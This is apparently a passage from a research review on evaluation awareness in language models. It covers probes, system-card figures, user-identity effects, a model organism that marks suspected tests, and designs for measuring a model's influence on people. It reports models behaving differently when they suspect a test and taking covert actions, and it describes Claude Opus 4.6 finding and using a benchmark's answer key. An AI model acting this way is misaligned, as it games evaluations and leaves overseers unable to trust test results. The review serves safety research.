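A model states *verbalised awareness* in its visible reasoning, whereas *unverbalised awareness* affects its behaviour without appearing in that reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compares what six open models represent internally with what they write.

The researchers built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. They subtracted the model's average internal state for one kind of prompt from its average for the other to get a direction from "evaluator" to "user", then checked where other prompts fell along it. In every model, at the best layer, the probe distinguished honesty-test prompts from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7, better than a random direction did. However, the test prompts and the users' messages also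 differ in subject and style, so the probe may partly have picked up those differences, which Garg would count as the floor.

Next, each model answered 1,000 prompts from the honesty test three times, and GPT-5.4 rated how far each response showed awareness of being tested, from 0 to 3. At least 93.9% of every model's responses scored 0. Models were not noticeably more likely to mention a test on the prompts that the probe scored as most test-like. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 in size, and for most models a random direction did as well. With so few mentions, even a perfect probe could have shown only a moderate correlation, but it should have clearly beaten a random direction.

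Pushing the internal state towards the "evaluator" end made models mention tests more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on the same scale. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes without predicting which prompts will lead it to write about tests.

Heidari and colleagues also examined versions of the Olmo models from successive stages of training, which the developers publish. The distinction between tests and ordinary use was already present after pretraining. It became sharper when developers trained the models on example answers, then changed little. Models therefore don't need training on human approval to learn what a test looks like, presumably because pretraining text contains many exam questions.

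### Figures from developers' system cards

A *system card* is a document in which a developer describes a new model and the results of its safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, includes results from the UK AI Security Institute. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes these results.

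| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The answers given afterwards suggest that awareness rose, even though mentions of it fell by four fifths. However, a question can prompt a model to notice something it missed while working.

Heidari and colleagues recount from Anthropic's card that an outside organisation declined to issue an assessment of Opus 4.6's alignment because the model verbalised awareness of being tested so often that the tests would be unreliable. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a commentary on the card, identifies the organisation as Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Another tester saw the model mention tests in 2.3% of cases. Such rates evidently depend on the particular set of tests as well as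 the model, and can't be carried over from one set to another.

Other figures from the cards vary just as widely. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 verbalised awareness 20% of the time early in its training and 80% later. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure for Claude Opus 4.7 at about 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation.

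Internal evidence usually shows more recognition than a model's reasoning does. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an Anthropic method that puts a model's internal states into words. It found signs of recognition on about 26% of problems in a well-known programming benchmark, in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, and in under 1% of real conversations that users agreed to share.

*Evaluation Awareness*, an online digest of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, breaks down the model's turns in an audit of its behaviour:

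- 83.0% showed no awareness;
- 9.4% were unclear;
- 6.5% showed awareness only in the model's internal state;
- 0.8% showed it only in the text;
- 0.3% showed it in both.

Unverbalised awareness was thus about six times as common as verbalised awareness. But the internal method clearly detected awareness in only about a quarter of the 1.1% of turns where the model openly mentioned a test, so it probably also misses some cases where the model is aware but doesn't say so.

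More recent cards don't show a steady trend in how often models mention tests. Anthropic describes verbalised awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 as "significantly higher than in prior models". It calls Claude Mythos 5's awareness of tests and reasoning about grades "significant, and not always verbalized". *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on another card, notes that Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more than its recent predecessors by one of Anthropic's measures, but data from Petri, an auditing tool, suggested the opposite.

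OpenAI tracks *verbalised metagaming*, which its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines as reasoning, in the visible text, about how the model will be graded or rewarded. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on LessWrong, puts the rate at 50% or more in one contrived test. Transformer, an AI news publication, reported that Astra verbalised much more awareness than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Apollo concluded that this weakened its tests. METR, another organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a security evaluation seemed to focus mainly on how the scorer worked.

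A model that reasons about its grade is doing more than recognising a test. If a person assigns the grade and the model considers how she would mark different answers, it is predicting its own effect on her. The model may reason in much the same way when a program assigns the grade, but then there is no person whose reaction it could predict.

### Knowing who is asking

People often let a model know who they are. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, includes the user's account email address in the text the model reads. In *User awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce tested whether such information changes a model's answers to questions unrelated to the user.

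They made up 280 identities in four groups of 70:

- well-known people in AI, with an emphasis on safety researchers;
- invented people with the same employers;
- celebrities from outside AI, such as actors and athletes;
- ordinary Americans, also invented, as a baseline.

In the main experiments, Claude received an email address, a name and a line about the person's work. In a preliminary check, when a "user" asked what Claude knew about them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled specific achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous people.

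Claude then completed four tasks under each identity, with about 100 items per task. In the first, it chose what to do in a dilemma, such as whether to give a food voucher reserved for enrolled families to a starving person who wasn't enrolled, then rated its confidence that it would really act that way. In the other tasks, it estimated its chance of solving very hard exam questions, graded chatbot answers out of 10, and responded to requests that might be harmful. Sonnet 4.6 did the grading task and Claude Sonnet 5 did the other three.

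The average differences between well-known AI people and ordinary users were small but very unlikely to be chance:

| Outcome | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Confidence in its own chosen action | −1.4 points |
| Estimated chance of solving a hard problem | −1.5 points |
| Grade out of 10 | −0.11 |
| How often it reasoned before stating its confidence | +4.0 points |
| How often it reasoned about borderline requests | +10 points |

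(The first two and last two rows are in percentage points.) Claude refused borderline requests about as often as before. Invented employees of the same organisations produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so both the employer and the name seem to matter. Fame alone doesn't explain the results, since the celebrities' average was close to that of ordinary users in a repeat of the dilemma task with reasoning turned off.

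Some individuals produced much larger shifts. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own actions fell by 5.0 points. Ordinary users' averages had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so this was nearly eight standard deviations from the baseline. The share of trials in which Claude reasoned was also 25 points higher for her, and the share of its responses to her borderline requests that were suspicious was 7.3 points lower. For Emily Bender, a linguist, suspicion rose by 14 points. In the study's ranking of all 280 identities by effect size, the 23 safety researchers took the top five places and eight of the top ten. Zhong and colleagues stress that the shifts reflect what a model has learned to associate with a name and are not evidence of what these people have done.

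They then compared how 24 models from six families responded to Askell, two invented Anthropic employees and two ordinary users. Of the 24 models, 22 reported less confidence to Askell than to the ordinary users, significantly so in 16 cases, and nearly as many gave lower grades. No model shifted significantly the other way. Newer models didn't show consistently larger or smaller shifts.

Newer models generally mentioned the user or a test less often in their reasoning. GLM-4.6, an older model, mentioned who the user was in 64% of its reasoning traces and the possibility of a test in 31%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 30% and 7.7%. In the latest GPT and Claude models, both were below 3%, although user identity still affected their answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the exception among recent models, mentioning the user's identity in 63% of its traces.

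This decline may not contradict Anthropic's statement that Sonnet 5 verbalises awareness more than earlier models. Anthropic was reporting on its own alignment tests, while Zhong and colleagues asked short questions about dilemmas and grades. Developers of closed models also often release only a summary of the reasoning, which could omit a passing remark about the user.

Several features of the study limit how far the results generalise. The researchers chose tasks on which a pilot had found an effect, and dropped tasks with more objective answers, on which the pilot had found none. They measured answers to fixed questions, not performance on long tasks. The identities with the largest effects also vary between models. Of the 280 identities tested on GLM-5.2, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had the largest effect. An invented employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation,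 ranked second, and Askell ranked 45th.

### Sensitivity without prediction

These results show that models are sensitive to who is observing them, but not that they predict the observer's reaction. Claude is less confident when Askell asks, possibly because it expects her to distrust an overconfident answer. Alternatively, text that mentions safety researchers may often discuss how unreliable models' self-descriptions are, so that a researcher's name makes cautious words more probable. In that case, the model need not represent anyone reading or judging the answer.

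By the criteria for situational awareness set out earlier, the study shows unprompted use of information about the reader. It doesn't show reaction or contrast, because nobody measured what the model predicted the reader would think of one answer compared with another.

In the main experiment, the model's visible reasoning mentioned the user's identity in only 0.84% of the trials that the researchers checked. When they turned the reasoning off, about 80% of the shift in confidence for well-known AI people remained. When the researchers instead gave an invented user a job description, such as testing Claude for misaligned behaviour, the shift was larger, but turning the reasoning off cut it by more than half. A job description may therefore affect confidence partly through explicit thought about the reader, and a famous name mostly by some other route, which could still include a prediction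 that the model doesn't write down.

As with the flattering chatbot, a researcher could change the expected reaction by telling the model that Askell prefers bold estimates, and see whether its confidence rises. Or the researcher could tell the model that its answer will go straight into a database that Askell never reads. If the shift stayed the same, a prediction of her reaction probably wouldn't be the cause. Zhong and colleagues didn't report such a test, but they did give the grader detailed marking criteria, and three of the four sets closed the gap between users. Detailed criteria seem to reduce the effect of the reader's identity.

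The study also makes models' self-descriptions harder to use. A model with privileged access to its own behaviour should report the same confidence to everyone, unless it would also behave differently for different people. A safety researcher who asks Claude how it would act may get a more hesitant but no more accurate answer than its users would.

### A model trained to mark its suspicions

Unverbalised awareness is difficult to study because researchers don't know when it occurs. They can't ask the model without changing the situation, and they can't rely on where a prompt came from, because a model may mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request. Donnelly and colleagues avoided this problem by building a *model organism*, a model that researchers deliberately give a certain property in order to study it.

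They started with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, and proceeded in two stages:

1. They trained it on about 164,000 invented documents about a fictional family of models called X100. According to these documents, an X100 model adds a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believes that someone is evaluating it.
2. The model then used the sign but also wrote at length about whether it was being tested. The researchers had another model cut those passages from its reasoning, and trained it to prefer the edited versions.

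When the finished model suspects it is being evaluated, it mostly gives the sign without discussing the suspicion. In the main condition, where a prompt identified it as an X100 model, it used the sign on over 99% of questions from two standard knowledge tests and on 15% of real users' messages. When the prompt also stated that this was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset where the researchers tried this. The sign therefore depends on whether the model judges that it is being evaluated, not just on the question's format.

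The sign doesn't capture every kind of suspicion, though. On HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, the model used it on only 5% of requests, but on 94% when the prompt described the session as an evaluation. The original Qwen model tended to mention a test when a question looked like an exam or when a request seemed designed to probe its behaviour. The sign tracked the first kind of mention fairly well but didn't track the second at all. The model rarely used the sign on tasks that involved using tools, even when the prompt announced an evaluation.

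Donnelly and colleagues labelled each answer by whether it contained the sign, then tested methods for detecting awareness from the model's internal state before the sign appears. They again used the AUROC, here to measure how well each method separated answers that would contain the sign from those that wouldn't, and took the median over four datasets. At the most informative position, just before the model begins to reason, the best probe reached 0.66. A method that translates internal states into likely words reached 0.72, and a second model trained to answer questions about internal states reached 0.63. No method was reliable across all four datasets.

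One of the weaker probes, which came from the same 16 pairs of prompts that Heidari and colleagues used, had a median of 0.49, no better than guessing. A direction can therefore separate a benchmark from real messages overall without showing which individual prompts a model takes for a test. Yet when the researchers pushed the model's internal state along this direction, the sign appeared on 41% of the HarmBench requests instead of 5%. As in Heidari and colleagues' experiment, the direction was better for changing the model's behaviour than for predicting it.

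This was a single model with an artificial habit, and its awareness isn't completely hidden, because the sign is itself a kind of statement. The researchers built the detectors on the original model, which had never learned what the sign meant. Better detectors might succeed, but an overseer can't yet rely on any of these methods to tell whether a particular answer came from a model that suspected a test.

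### Whether recognising a test changes much

In some experiments, recognising an evaluation strongly affected how models behaved. OpenAI and Apollo, in work summarised by Vishwarupe and colleagues, found that a model took more covert actions when they suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and fewer when they added thoughts about being evaluated. They also found that training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but made models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising the tests.

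The effect can also be undesirable. In another case that Vishwarupe and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 was answering difficult web-research questions when it noticed that they looked like benchmark questions. It guessed which benchmark they came from, found the answer key and used it. Recognising the test changed the model's behaviour, but the model only needed to work out where to find the answers and didn't need to predict anyone's reaction.

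The wider evidence is mixed, according to a review by Donnelly and colleagues. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' internal sense of being tested and found that the size and direction of the resulting change in behaviour on safety questions varied by model. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that models often behave more safely when they verbalise awareness of being tested. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) found that models that had learned how evaluations are designed may score as safer even if they never mention a test. However, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted or removed statements of awareness in the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on the models' answers.

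Zhong and colleagues did not find an effect of recognising a person in every test. Refusals did not change on average for well-known AI people, and the researchers detected no effect in the pilot tasks that they dropped, such as judging whether a transcript showed reward hacking.

These studies may disagree less than they seem to. They measure different behaviour, and a decision about whether to hide an action from an overseer probably depends more on who is watching than an answer to a factual question does. They also change different things. Deleting the sentence "this looks like a test" from a model's reasoning doesn't remove the recognition if the model also represents it internally. Small effects from such edits therefore show that the sentence has little influence on the answer, but not how much influence the recognition has. Adding the sentence may overstate the effect of recognition,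 because it may prompt caution in a model that would never have suspected a test.

A model can also behave differently in tests without recognising that it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a study by the UK AI Security Institute in which measured sycophancy differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was a question. If a test contained mostly questions and real users mostly made statements, the model's sycophancy in the test would differ from its sycophancy in use.

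## How to evaluate a model's knowledge of its own influence

Studies of belief shift and of test recognition each measure only part of a model's ability to predict its own effects on people. The forecasters in PUPPET, for example, read conversations that had already ended. A complete test would have a model predict how someone will respond to its answer before they see it, then compare the prediction with what they later think and do. It would also check whether the model predicts the effects of its own answers better than another model does, and whether it uses those predictions.

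### Three kinds of influence

In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the UK AI Security Institute, Gausen defines influence as convincing a person to do, believe or feel something they otherwise wouldn't have. The institute divides the ability to influence people into deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking. The last column of the table lists what a study could measure in the case of the woman who is thinking of resigning.

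| Ability | The institute's definition | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Deliberately and strategically misinforming a user | Whether she believes a false claim about her notice period |
| Persuasion | Directly convincing a user to adopt a belief or take an action | How strongly she favours resigning, and whether she resigns |
| Relationship-seeking | Writing in ways that encourage a user to treat the model as a social partner | How attached she feels, and how often she comes back |

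A chatbot may combine persuasion, attachment and deception, for instance by using rapport to make an argument more convincing. A study should still ask the model for a separate forecast of each, because it could be good at predicting opinions and bad at predicting attachment. For deception, researchers also need separate evidence of what the model takes to be true. If a chatbot gives a user the wrong notice period by mistake, it has misinformed her but not deceived her.

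Gausen reports that in the institute's month-long experiment with 3,500 people, participants sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less. It therefore matters whether a model predicts how much people will seek companionship or how much they will enjoy it. A prediction based on the assumption that people return to what they enjoy would have been wrong about one of the two.

### Predict, randomise, measure

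Gausen lists five ways to study influence, ranging from checking whether a model refuses to manipulate people to running randomised trials. The cheaper methods mostly examine what the model writes. She considers randomised trials the gold standard because how much a message influences someone also depends on who they are, what they already think and how long they have been talking to the model.

A trial of own-effect prediction could run as follows:

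1. A participant describes a decision that she is facing and rates from 0 to 100 how strongly she favours resigning now.
2. The model writes the answer that it would normally send. The researchers obtain an alternative answer and save both, so that nobody can change them.
3. A separate copy of the model reads her message and both answers. It predicts her rating after each answer, both immediately and four weeks later, and gives a range for each prediction.
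4. A random draw decides which answer she receives. She doesn't see the predictions.
5. She rates the statement again straight away. Four weeks later she rates it once more and reports what she has done.

Saving the model's answers before asking it to predict their effects prevents the request from changing the answers. It also stops the model from writing an answer that makes an earlier prediction come true. The participant mustn't see the predictions, because they could influence her later behaviour, and it would no longer be an independent check on them.

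The researchers could also ask another copy of the model to make its predictions before any answer exists. That copy has to predict both what the model will say and how the person will react. If its predictions are much worse than those of a copy that has seen the answer, a good part of the error comes from the model's poor knowledge of its own behaviour.

In a longer conversation, the random draw would determine only the first answer, so the model would have to predict the rest of the conversation, including its own later messages. Moore and colleagues asked people for a rating after every message, which shows when a belief changed, but they warn that repeated questions can themselves change people's answers. One remedy is to question a random half of the participants only at the start and the end.

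Some people won't reply to the follow-up survey. If those who resigned are busy looking for work and ignore it, both answers will look harmless based on the remaining participants. Researchers should at least check whether more people drop out after one answer than after the other.

### Scoring the level and the contrast

The *level* is the rating that a person ends up with, and the *contrast* is the difference that the choice of answer makes to it. Suppose people who receive draft A, the flattering answer, end up at 58 on average, and people who receive draft B, the careful one, end up at 55. Two hypothetical models, X and Y, made these predictions:

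| | After draft A | After draft B | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 58 | 55 | 3 |
| Model X | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Model Y | 48 | 45 | 3 |

Model X's estimates of how willing people are to resign are closer for both drafts, but it greatly overestimates the effect of flattery. Model Y underestimates people's willingness to resign under both drafts, but it predicts the difference between them exactly. An overseer who wants to know how the chatbot affects people should prefer model Y.

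A language model can predict people's answers about as well as a simple statistical model and still be worse at predicting how an intervention will change them. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* covers an experiment that tested 11 ways of changing people's views and behaviour on climate change, with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three language models predicted individual answers with an average error of 24 to 26 points out of 100, compared with 23 to 24 for two simple statistical models. But the language models' errors about the interventions' effects were about twice as large as the statistical models' errors, at roughly 9 points compared with 4.

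A prompt that helps a model predict people's answers can make it worse at predicting how an intervention changes those answers. The researchers looked for the prompt that best reproduced the answers of people who had received no intervention, as a developer without experimental data might. That prompt included examples of answers from similar people, and it made the predicted effects less accurate in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome.

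Scoring the predicted contrast for an individual is harder, because nobody can observe how the same person would have responded to the other draft. Researchers can instead group people by the contrast the model predicted for them. Suppose the model predicted a large effect of flattery for half the participants and a small one for the rest. Because the drafts were assigned at random within each half, researchers can measure the actual effect in both. If the effect is 5 points in the first half and 1 in the second, the model's predictions help identify who is susceptible to flattery. If it is 3 points in both, the predictions may be accurate on average but don't identify who is more susceptible.

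### Is it self-knowledge?

A model could predict its effects on people accurately without knowing anything special about itself. To test whether it has such knowledge, researchers need a second model and a crossed design, in which models A and B each write answers and each predict people's reactions to both sets. Researchers should randomly assign each participant to read one model's answers, so that the two groups of readers are comparable.

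Suppose the correlations between predicted and measured belief shifts come out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Texts by model A | Texts by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions by model A | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Predictions by model B | 0.49 | 0.43 |

Someone who looked only at the first row would conclude that model A understands its own influence, since it does 0.08 better on its own texts. But model B also does 0.06 better on model A's texts. Reactions to those texts are simply easier to predict, perhaps because model A is more blatant or because its readers' reactions vary more. The self-advantage is what remains:

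(0.50 − 0.42) − (0.49 − 0.43) = 0.02.

This calculation also removes any difference in general forecasting skill. If model B were worse by the same amount at predicting reactions to both sets of texts, the result would still be 0.02.

Li and colleagues used a similar design to study test recognition, with each of six models judging transcripts from all six. On a scale from 0 to 1 for resemblance to a test, transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.155 lower than the others. Whether the judge came from the same model family as the transcript's author made a difference of only 0.023. Without the crossed design, the lower scores for Claude's transcripts could easily have been mistaken for a peculiarity of how Claude judges itself.

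The researchers should then repeat the predictions under three conditions: no authorship label, a true label, and a false label. If model A's advantage appears only with true labels, it is probably applying knowledge about itself. If the label "You wrote this" raises model A's predictions as much on model B's texts as on its own, the label has triggered a general assumption, such as that model A's writing is persuasive.

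An advantage that persists without labels is harder to interpret. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reviews experiments in which models predict their own outputs. It attributes their advantage at predicting themselves to each model's access to its own learned concepts, and doesn't treat it as evidence that models observe their own processing. Adding a model nearly identical to model A as a third forecaster would show whether similarity alone explains the advantage.

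The two forecasters also need the same information. If model A can still read the reasoning it wrote while drafting, it has information that model B lacks. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* finds that models explain themselves better than other models explain them, and mentions access to this reasoning as a possible reason. The advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't write such reasoning, so access to it can't be the whole explanation there.

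An outside analyst that has read records of model A's past behaviour is a useful comparison. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models read their own measured history, and their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.19 on average. A separate model's predictions from the same records reached 0.28. If an analyst also predicts people's reactions better than model A does, an overseer has little reason to ask model A about itself.

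### How many conversations this takes

A self-advantage of 0.02 is very hard to detect. Correlations vary by chance from one sample to the next, although the crossed design helps because both models predict the reactions of the same people, so some of the chance variation cancels out. If the two models' predictions correlate at 0.8 with each other, the standard error of the self-advantage is roughly

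0.78 / √n,

where n is the number of conversations per author. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. For an effect of 0.02, that means about 12,000 conversations with each model's texts, or 24,000 in all. If the models' predictions correlate at only 0.5, the total rises to nearly 60,000.

A study the size of PUPPET, with about 500 conversations per author, would have a margin of error of about 0.07. It could probably detect a self-advantage of 0.10 but would provide almost no evidence about one of 0.02. This precision may be enough, since an advantage too small to show up in 1,000 conversations is unlikely to matter much to an overseer. Researchers should state in advance the smallest advantage they care about, so that nobody mistakes an inconclusive result for evidence of no advantage.

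With PUPPET's spread of about 22 points, a study needs about 1,700 participants to detect an average difference of 3 points between two drafts. Testing whether the model can predict who is more susceptible takes four times as many, about 6,700, if the effect differs by 3 points between the two halves of the sample.

Human participants account for most of the cost. Once researchers have the conversations and ratings, they can ask any number of models for predictions, with and without labels, at little extra cost, but they have to keep the results out of later models' training data.

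### Does the model act on its predictions?

A model may accurately predict people's reactions when asked but ignore those predictions when it writes. To test whether it uses them, researchers should change the reaction it expects while keeping the task the same. Grading an essay against a fixed standard is a better task for this than giving career advice, because the right grade doesn't depend on anyone's feelings, whereas facts about the user often change what the best career advice is.

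Suppose a user asks a chatbot to grade an essay out of 10. The researchers vary what she says about the essay, and ask a separate copy of the model how pleased she would be with an 8 compared with a 5. These numbers are also invented.

| What the user says | Predicted gain in pleasure from the higher grade | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger wrote it | 0 | 6.0 |
| She wrote it | +40 | 7.1 |
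| She wrote it and distrusts high grades | −10 | 5.9 |

A habit of generosity to authors would raise the grade in both of the last two cases. Here the grade changes with the expected reaction, which suggests that the prediction is influencing the grade.

The chatbot may instead take her remark about high grades as an instruction to be strict. To test this, the researchers could add a case in which she makes the same remark but the grade goes straight into a colleague's spreadsheet and she never sees it. If the chatbot is still strict, it is following what it takes to be her wishes. If the grade returns to about 7, neither her wishes nor her reaction explains the pattern well, and habit again becomes the more likely explanation. A grade near 6 would fit the prediction account best, because the chatbot would have no reaction to predict and so would apply its ordinary standard.

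Evaluators should also include an irrelevant remark, such as which city the person lives in. Almost any change to a prompt alters a model's output slightly, so the expected reaction should have a clearly larger effect than the irrelevant remark.

### When the model may notice the test

All these experiments depend on the model behaving in the study as it would elsewhere. Researchers can make that more likely or check it in several ways, each of which has a weakness.

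Evaluators can assign user identities at random, as the Transluce researchers did, so that any difference in the answers must come from the identity. But a name can change a model's answers without the model predicting how the user will react, and an unlikely name may make the model suspicious.

Evaluators can make a test more realistic by using real requests and ordinary tools. They can then check whether people who haven't been told which conversations are tests can identify them. It is encouraging if people do no better than chance, but a model may notice patterns that people don't.

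Researchers can also hide the scoring criteria so that the model can't tailor its answers to them. For example, a model told that the study measures satisfaction may adjust its answers to please users. But without the criteria, the model may guess what the reader wants. Transluce found that giving the model detailed scoring criteria mostly removed the differences between users, so hiding the criteria could increase the behaviour under study. One solution is to test the model both with and without the criteria and report the difference.

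Finally, researchers can look in the model's internal state for signs that it recognises a test. Outsiders seldom have the access to commercial models that this requires, and a model that recognises a test may still answer as it would have otherwise.

### TRACE: narrowing the claim

Since no test is perfectly realistic, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose adjusting what developers claim on the basis of their tests. Their procedure is called TRACE, for Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation. It revolves around a quantity they call the *evaluation differential*:

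rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions − its rate in conditions like ordinary use.

Researchers can't tell from an overall average whether a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. If half the sample comes from each, a model that behaves well in every test and never in ordinary use scores 50%, and so does a model that behaves well half the time in both. More runs of the same kind won't distinguish the two models unless researchers score the two conditions separately.

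An audit under TRACE has five steps:

1. State the claim precisely, including the behaviour, the conditions and any threshold.
2. Build test-like and ordinary-looking versions of the same task, and check how easily people or other models can tell them apart.
3. Collect whatever evidence of test recognition is available.
4. Run the task in ordinary-looking conditions, then remove suspicious clues one at a time to see which of them change the behaviour.
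5. Rewrite the claim so that it covers only what the evidence supports.

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the last step with an invented evaluation in which a model schemes in 5% of cases. The developer claims that the rate in ordinary use is at most 10%. If other evidence suggests a differential of −20 percentage points, which puts the rate in use at 25%, the developer has to withdraw that claim but can still report the 5% as a result under test conditions.

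If a model did something in a test, then it can do it, even if it behaves differently in deployment. A claim about how often it does so is weaker if its behavior differs a lot between tests and deployment. If nobody can estimate that difference, the auditor treats the claim about frequency as weakened until someone can.

The auditor may have up to four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Access it requires | Main limit |
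|---|---|---|
| Behaviour differs between the two conditions | Ordinary access and many runs | Doesn't reveal the cause |
| The model writes that it suspects a test | Its output, and its reasoning if visible | Misses unstated recognition, and training can suppress it |
| The internal state represents a test | Usually the developer's cooperation | Doesn't show that behaviour changed |
| Removing a clue changes behaviour | Ordinary access and many runs | Expensive, and can miss clues that work in combination |

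TRACE gives priority to the first because safety claims are about behaviour, and because outside auditors can collect it. Causes other than test recognition, such as the effect of users' phrasing on sycophancy, can call for the same kind of restriction.

A developer applying the procedure to a model's predictions of its own effects would replace "This chatbot doesn't inflate grades to please users" with something like "This chatbot didn't inflate grades in 2,000 test conversations, but people could tell most of those conversations from real ones." The second statement is much less reassuring, but it describes what the developer found.

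The weak point is the ordinary-looking version, because ordinary use varies a great deal, and some tasks exist only as tests and may have no sensible ordinary version. Developers could also train a model to behave consistently on the clues that auditors are known to check while leaving it inconsistent elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues have applied TRACE to published incidents but took no new measurements, so TRACE's value in a live audit is still unproven.

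### Simulated users

Trials with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so some evaluations use a language model to play the user. Results so far suggest that this can give a rough ranking of chatbots but is unreliable for measuring how people respond to a particular answer.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the best direct comparison of simulated and real users. In the experiment, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. GPT-4o then played each participant in the same experiment, using a profile the person had provided two years earlier. The simulated users reproduced the overall ranking of the four versions, but they predicted individuals' choices far less accurately than those people's own earlier choices suggest is possible. They also talked about different subjects than the real participants did.

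Simulated users tend to be too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators were too cooperative, lacked realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback than the people did. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users used polite expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for real people. If a study used such users to compare draft A with draft B, they would probably respond positively to both.

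If simulated users were too polite by the same amount in both conditions being compared, it wouldn't matter much, because the difference between the conditions would stay the same. But simulators can also get that difference wrong. Huang (2026) found this in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, using real conversations in which an assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Several models wrote the user's next message. One of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, also judged whether each real or simulated message pushed back against the assistant, without being told who had written it.

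| | Push back after a challenge | Push back after an endorsement | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |

The Claude figures come from about 200 conversations, and the others from almost 1,800. Luna mostly reacted to whether the assistant was right. In one conversation, the user claimed that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

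Luna's insensitivity is probably somewhat smaller than it appears in the table. After a challenge it often wrote messages such as "I meant ...", and when these were inspected, about half actually insisted on the original point. The comparison also isn't randomised, since assistants don't challenge people at random. Still, the differences between the simulators are large enough that researchers should check each one against real users before relying on it. Showing Luna real users' replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to theirs without making it more sensitive to what the assistant had said.

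A simulated person's traits can change depending on the answers they receive. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. The model playing him may portray him as a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language, or as less active if the coach speaks in general terms. The two groups of simulated users then differ in more than the coaching they received, so the experiment is no longer randomised.

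To detect this, Lin and colleagues ask simulated users about something that the answer can't have affected. The woman's savings on the day before the conversation are a good example. Suppose 60% of simulated women say they have savings after reading draft A, and 40% after draft B. The distance between the two distributions is

½ × (|0.6 − 0.4| + |0.4 − 0.6|) = 0.2.

The association between draft and savings should be close to zero, apart from chance variation. If it is 0.2, draft A's apparent effect on resignations may arise partly because richer women received that draft. Stating each woman's savings in her profile from the start would help. Lin and colleagues found that adding such relevant details substantially reduced the bias, while less relevant details helped inconsistently and sometimes made it worse.

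Simulated users are useful for rehearsing a study, for instance to find confusing instructions or a chatbot that breaks down after three messages. Researchers who also want to use them for measurement should run part of the experiment with people and check whether the simulated users show the same differences between conditions, not just the same typical replies. Otherwise a chatbot's prediction may match the simulated reaction only because both come from similar language models.

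### Consent and harm

These studies try to change what people think, and some hide how they do it. In PUPPET, Shen and colleagues gave a chatbot secret aims and treated the study as authorised deception. An ethics board reviewed it, participants consented to the procedure without learning the chatbot's aim, and the researchers revealed the aim at the end. They also avoided extreme and illegal topics, which protected participants but, as they acknowledge, means the study may underestimate manipulation where more is at stake.

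The same conflict affects the trial of draft A and draft B. It would be wrong to randomly assign someone advice to quit her job if the researchers believed it would hurt her. They could instead compare two answers that a careful adviser might send, or study decisions that are easy to reverse. Either choice makes the study safer but leaves the most harmful answers untested on people.

The four-week follow-up makes it harder to decide when to debrief participants. If the researchers explain everything on the first day, the explanation will affect what participants say at the follow-up. If they wait, someone may act on a false belief in the meantime. A reasonable compromise is to correct false or risky advice immediately and hold back only the model's predictions until the study ends. Researchers should tell participants from the start that there will be a follow-up and a fuller explanation.

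The predictions also need protection, because a record that says a particular woman is easy to flatter is sensitive even if it is wrong, and could be useful to anyone who wanted to sell her something. Researchers should get consent to make such predictions and to link them to other data. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues asked participants for permission to link their new answers to those from two years before.

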